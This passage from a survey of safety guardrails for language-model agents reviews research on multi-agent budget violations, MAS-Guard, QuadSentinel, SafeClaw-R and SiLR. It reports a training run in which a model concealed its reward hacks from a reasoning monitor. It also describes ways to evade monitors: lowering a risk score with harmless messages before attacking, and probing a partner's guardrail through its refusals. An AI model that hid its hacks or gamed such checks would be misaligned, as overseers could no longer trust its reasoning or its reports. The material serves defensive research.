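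Google found an example of how training can undermine this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the same run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results.

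During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Counting mentions would therefore have made the model appear to be improving.

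In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the drop.

Penalising a safety filter's corrections worked better for the simulated ship and cars, because those filters calculated their corrections from positions and speeds. A policy could avoid the penalty only by changing the actions it proposed. A language model writes the reasoning that its monitor reads, so it can avoid a penalty on that reasoning by writing something else, and still take the shortcut. Google cites this episode as an example of why it does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

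## What happens when several guarded language-model agents interact?

A guardrail that works for one agent may fail for a team, because each guardrail checks only part of what the team does. For example, a gate can enforce a spending cap exactly on one agent, but separate gates cannot do this for two agents that share a budget. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues in general terms that a network can get out of control even if every agent complies with its own rules.

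### Two caps and one budget

Suppose a user has $500 for a trip and asks one agent to book a flight and another to book a hotel. Each agent's guardrail blocks any payment that would take that agent's own spending above $500. The flight and hotel cost $300 each. Both payments pass, so the user spends $600 although neither agent exceeded its cap.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. The budget is protected if a single component, called a ledger, approves payments one at a time against the total, or if each agent has a quota and the quotas add up to the budget.

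| How the guardrails check | Flight, $300 | Hotel, $300 | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts only its own agent's spending | Allowed | Allowed | $600 |
| Both read the running total at the same moment | Allowed | Allowed | $600 |
| A ledger approves one payment at a time | Allowed | Blocked | $300 |
| Quotas of $300 and $200 | Allowed | Blocked | $300 |

Quotas are a contract like those for shields, but they can leave part of the budget unused, just as fixed shares of a CBF constraint can make agents move more slowly than safety requires. If the flight costs only $150, the hotel agent still can't spend $300, even though the $450 total would be within the shared budget.

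Heng tested these remedies on a team of three agents that shared a limit of 20 command runs. Without a shared check, the team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times as many runs as allowed. When the agents could see the live count, they mostly ignored the limit and still exceeded it in four of five trials. They never exceeded it with a ledger or quotas, but this follows from the design, so the live-count result is more informative.

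A ledger can cap the agents' total spending, but it doesn't make them share the budget fairly. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, reports a test in which four agents drew on one pool capped at $0.05. They spent $0.04, so the cap held. But the pool served requests in order of arrival, and the agents got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. An agent that learned to ask early could take most of the pool without breaking any rule.

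Agents that delegate work to other agents need the same accounting at every level. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that total use stays within the original budget if what each agent uses itself, plus the budgets it hands out, never exceeds what it received. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies shrinking limits of this kind to other quantities too, including the number of irreversible actions, and tracks them with infrastructure outside the agents.

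Mistakes in the accounting can still break the guarantee. An early version of the software in *Concordat* (2026) accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $500 could hand over −$100 and end up with $600. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a problem with refunds. Suppose a coordinator gives $300 to the flight agent and $200 to a hotel agent, which doesn't reply in time. The coordinator takes back the $200 and gives it to a second hotel agent. If the first hotel agent's booking then goes through, the user has spent $700.

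### Harm from steps that each pass

A ledger can track the total of several agents' payments, but most messages can't be added up this way. Suppose agents are allowed to report the total pay of any team with more than five members. One agent reports $600,000 for a team of ten. After one person leaves, another agent reports $530,000 for the remaining nine. Both reports follow the rule, but together they reveal that the person who left earned $70,000.

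*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes several failures of this kind. In some attacks, fragments of text that look harmless separately become harmful when the system combines them. In others, trusted agents pass on an outsider's instruction until it reaches an agent with the power to act on it. Each handover looks valid to the agent that receives it, and the violation shows up only when someone traces the instruction back to its source.

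Adding another agent to check the work helps only if that agent has the missing information. In another of Heng's experiments, a language model read a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. Heng hid the last event, leaving three possible answers. The model got 12 to 17 of 40 tasks right, about what guessing would give, whether it reasoned longer, worked with a verifier or took a majority vote. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact raised the score to 40.

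Checking every handover can also miss a contradiction that involves the whole group. Suppose one agent matches customer A to record B, and another matches record B to customer C. Each match looks plausible, but A and C are different people. When Heng had agents with separate views merge sets of categories, 9 of 40 merges contained such a conflict. Checks on pairs of agents caught none. A check on the whole network removed all nine, but the repairs made the merged results less accurate.

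### Guardrails that see the whole team

*MAS-Guard*, by Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, combines checks inside each agent with a central policy. In their example, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for department statistics and a notification agent to email a summary. The system works as follows:

1. Local checks inspect user requests, tool calls and tool results. One of them looks for instructions hidden in what the database returns.
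2. The developer writes a charter for each agent, which sets out its role, its capabilities and the messages it may send and receive.
3. A central component, the control plane, enforces the charters. Ordinary code checks routes, message formats and capabilities, and a language model judges whether the content is allowed.
4. A violation leads to feedback for the agent, a request for the user's approval or a block. If the checks disagree, the strictest response applies.

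Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six sets of attacks with three agent models. Without guardrails, 27.1% to 30.9% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With MAS-Guard, 4.2% to 8.8% succeeded, and performance on harmless tasks met the researchers' target. The table shows how much each layer contributed for one model, GPT-5.6-Terra.

| Benchmark | Agents | No guardrail | Local checks only | Central checks only | Both |
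|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Several | 24.0% | 23.8% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak | Several | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| TAMAS | Several | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | One | 44.6% | 15.0% | 38.9% | 13.2% |
| OverThink | One | 34.5% | 0% | 34.8% | 0% |
| All six | | 27.1% | 7.8% | 22.0% | 4.8% |

The sixth benchmark, OmniLeak, is missing from the table because its attacks almost never worked on this model.

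The overall figures overstate how much the local checks help teams, because more than half of the attacks came from the two single-agent benchmarks. On ACIArena, where malicious instructions spread from agent to agent, local checks alone barely changed the attack success rate, while the central checks halved it. In one TAMAS case, a request to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records, which the local check allowed but the charter check blocked.

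Most of the central layer's benefit came from the language model that judges content. Used alone, the checks in ordinary code lowered the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. A stricter separation can work better against some attacks. FIDES, which keeps untrusted text away from the agent that makes the plan, let only 1.2% of the ACIArena attacks succeed but stopped few of those on Agent Security Bench.

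MAS-Guard accounts for the possibility that agents are compromised, but it assumes that the software connecting them is trustworthy and that it has access to every message they exchange. It cannot observe or undo what another company's agent does internally.

QuadSentinel, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, describe, also watches messages between agents, but checks them against logical rules. Before deployment, a language model translates a written policy into statements that can be true or false. "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes a rule that "this is sensitive" and "this publishes content" must never both be true. Four components then examine each message or action:

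1. The state tracker updates the statements most relevant to it, along with any that the rules for the tool require.
2. The threat watcher updates a risk score for the agent responsible.
3. The policy verifier tests whether the statements break a rule.
4. The referee allows or denies the step. A small model rules first, and a larger one reviews every denial.

On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, QuadSentinel blocked 85.2% of the harmful tasks and 2.3% of the harmless ones in a multi-agent system. With a single referee, it blocked all of the harmful tasks but also 34.1% of the harmless ones. Adding a second referee therefore removed most of the false alarms but let about 15% of the harmful tasks through. These tests used GPT-4o models, which are now old, so the trade-off may be different with current ones.

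QuadSentinel assumes that messages from any agent may be hostile, but that no agent can alter its rules or records. Its risk score has a weakness like that of the trust scores some robots keep for their neighbours. After each step, the new score is

α × old score + (1 − α) × risk of the latest step

If α is 0.9, an agent with a score of 0.8 can lower it to about 0.28 by sending ten harmless messages. When the score is lower, the tracker checks fewer statements and the referee tolerates more. A patient attacker could therefore behave well before attacking, although the paper doesn't test this.

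### Checks on every action and contracts between layers

In *SAFECLAW-R*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) check every action before it runs instead of giving one guard a view of the whole team. Their system protects OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants that manage email, calendars and files. They rated 20 of OpenClaw's 55 built-in skills as high or critical risks.

SafeClaw-R pairs each skill with an enforcement node that must run before it. The node can allow the action, change it, block it or ask the user. For example, before one agent emails a document summary that another agent wrote, a node checks the summary for phone numbers and addresses.

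On about 2,000 test requests involving Google's email, calendar and document services, the nodes made the right decision 95.2% of the time, compared with 61.6% for fixed text patterns. They wrongly stopped or questioned 3.4% of the harmless requests. They detected 97.8% of the threats in malicious add-on skills, but referred more of them to the user than they blocked. The nodes classified all 2,020 test scripts correctly, but these were only 20 scripts and cosmetic variations of them.

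All of these tests evaluate single requests, skills or scripts, so they show little about how guarded agents interact. SafeClaw-R doesn't need other agents to behave well, but every action must pass through its node. Even then, a node that checked each payment separately would allow the $600 trip unless it also tracked the shared total.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose contracts for language-model agents that hold with a stated probability. Their example is a care-home robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms. Three layers check its plan in turn:

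1. The user layer compares the plan with the instructions and policies. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
2. The operational layer checks whether the robot may act in the current situation. It blocks a visit to a room where staff are carrying out a procedure.
3. The functional layer controls the movement itself, for example with a CBF.

Each layer's guarantee is the assumption on which the next layer relies. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

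P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each layer works with a probability of 0.99, the robot is safe with a probability of at least 0.97, even if the layers tend to fail together. The paper reports no experiments. These probabilities would also be hard to estimate, because each step a language model takes depends on the earlier ones.

The framework covers only one agent. Its first layer checks instructions from a human and offers no guarantee about messages from other agents. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. That would help against hijacked instructions but would not stop agents from exceeding a shared budget. Two agents can each have a 99% chance of keeping to a $500 cap and still be likely to spend more than $500 between them.

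### When a guardrail blocks the repair

Most guardrails are designed to keep a safe system safe. If the system is already violating a safety constraint and the repair takes several steps, a rule that permits only actions with safe results blocks the first step, because the system is still unsafe after it.

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a language-model agent that controls a simulated power grid in which some lines start out overloaded. SiLR tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulation and allows it if no other line becomes overloaded and no overloaded line gets more than about 5% worse. The paper compares this rule with three others, first on three scenarios and then on a full set of 24.

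| What the gate requires | Grids repaired, 3 scenarios | Grids repaired, 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No overloaded lines at all | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Total overload rises by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No newly overloaded line | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| SiLR's rule | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The strictest gate was bound to fail, because Zhou and colleagues chose scenarios that no single action could repair. The comparison with the second gate is more informative, because total overload can fall while one line gets dangerously worse. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is almost twice as overloaded. SiLR rejects that action. But its 5% tolerance can compound, so an overload could grow by as much as 48% over the eight steps in each episode.

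SiLR needs an accurate simulator, and its tests involved only one agent. With two agents, the budget problem could return. Suppose a line has room for 10 more units and each agent plans to add 6. If each agent tests its plan on a copy of the current grid, both plans pass, but carrying out both overloads the line. Heng's remedy is to record what each proposal relied on and check that none of it has changed when the action takes effect.

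### When guardrails contradict one another

MAS-Guard settles disagreements by applying the strictest response, which favours safety but increases false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions, together they block about 14%. QuadSentinel's second referee can only overturn denials, so it can reduce false alarms but can also let harmful actions through.

Neither rule helps when the guardrails belong to different owners. Suppose a traveller's guardrail releases a payment only after the hotel confirms the booking, and the hotel's guardrail allows confirmation only after the payment arrives. Both sides are safe, but they deadlock as two robots can, and the booking never happens. The tests of MAS-Guard, QuadSentinel and SafeClaw-R each use one coordinated set of guardrails, so they don't measure how often this happens. Yang and colleagues review an attack in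 which blocking spread from agent to agent, but they describe the evidence on such loss of service as sparse.

Guardrails could also undo each other's work. In a telecom customer-service test, Heng silently reversed a change an agent had made. Agents with ordinary policy checks usually believed the job was done, and scored 0.07 out of 1. Agents with a system that remembered the change and notified them of the reversal made it again every time, and scored 1. But if another agent's guardrail had reversed the change on purpose, the two could keep making and reversing it indefinitely.

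### Do agents adapt to one another's guardrails?

Evidence on this question is limited. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 security evaluations, 42 of which kept the same agents throughout, and found little evidence about how trust changes during a run. Ten of the evaluations used deception games or negotiations, but the review doesn't report whether agents learned to exploit a partner's guardrail. QuadSentinel assumes an attacker who adapts, but it was tested on fixed tasks. Kachuee and colleagues keep their guardrails' exact instructions private, partly because attackers could use the guardrails' feedback to improve their attacks.

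There is better evidence that agents adapt to their own guardrails. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model with rewards based on SiLR's checks, then removed the gate. Without the gate, the model repaired 77.8% of grids before training and 84.4% after training with a detailed reward that tracked each line. Training made it worse when the reward was based only on the gate's verdicts (73.3%) or counted overloaded lines (66.7%). In those two cases, the model seems to have learned to rely on the gate, as robots can when they train behind a safety filter.

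Exploiting another agent's guardrail might not require training, because a language model can read a refusal and change its next offer. Suppose a hotel's agent is selling a room, normally $150, to a buyer's agent whose guardrail caps the price at $200. The hotel's agent starts at $400 and lowers the price by $10 after each refusal. If the buyer accepts any price its guardrail permits, it pays $200. The user has overpaid by $50 even though the cap held, and the hotel can start at $200 next time. A buyer that compared prices would avoid this, so the weakness lies partly in the buyer's own policy.

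Explaining a refusal makes it easier for the seller to learn the limit. QuadSentinel tells a blocked agent which rule it broke so that the agent can correct its proposal. If the agent passes that explanation to the seller, the seller learns the limit after one refusal instead of twenty.
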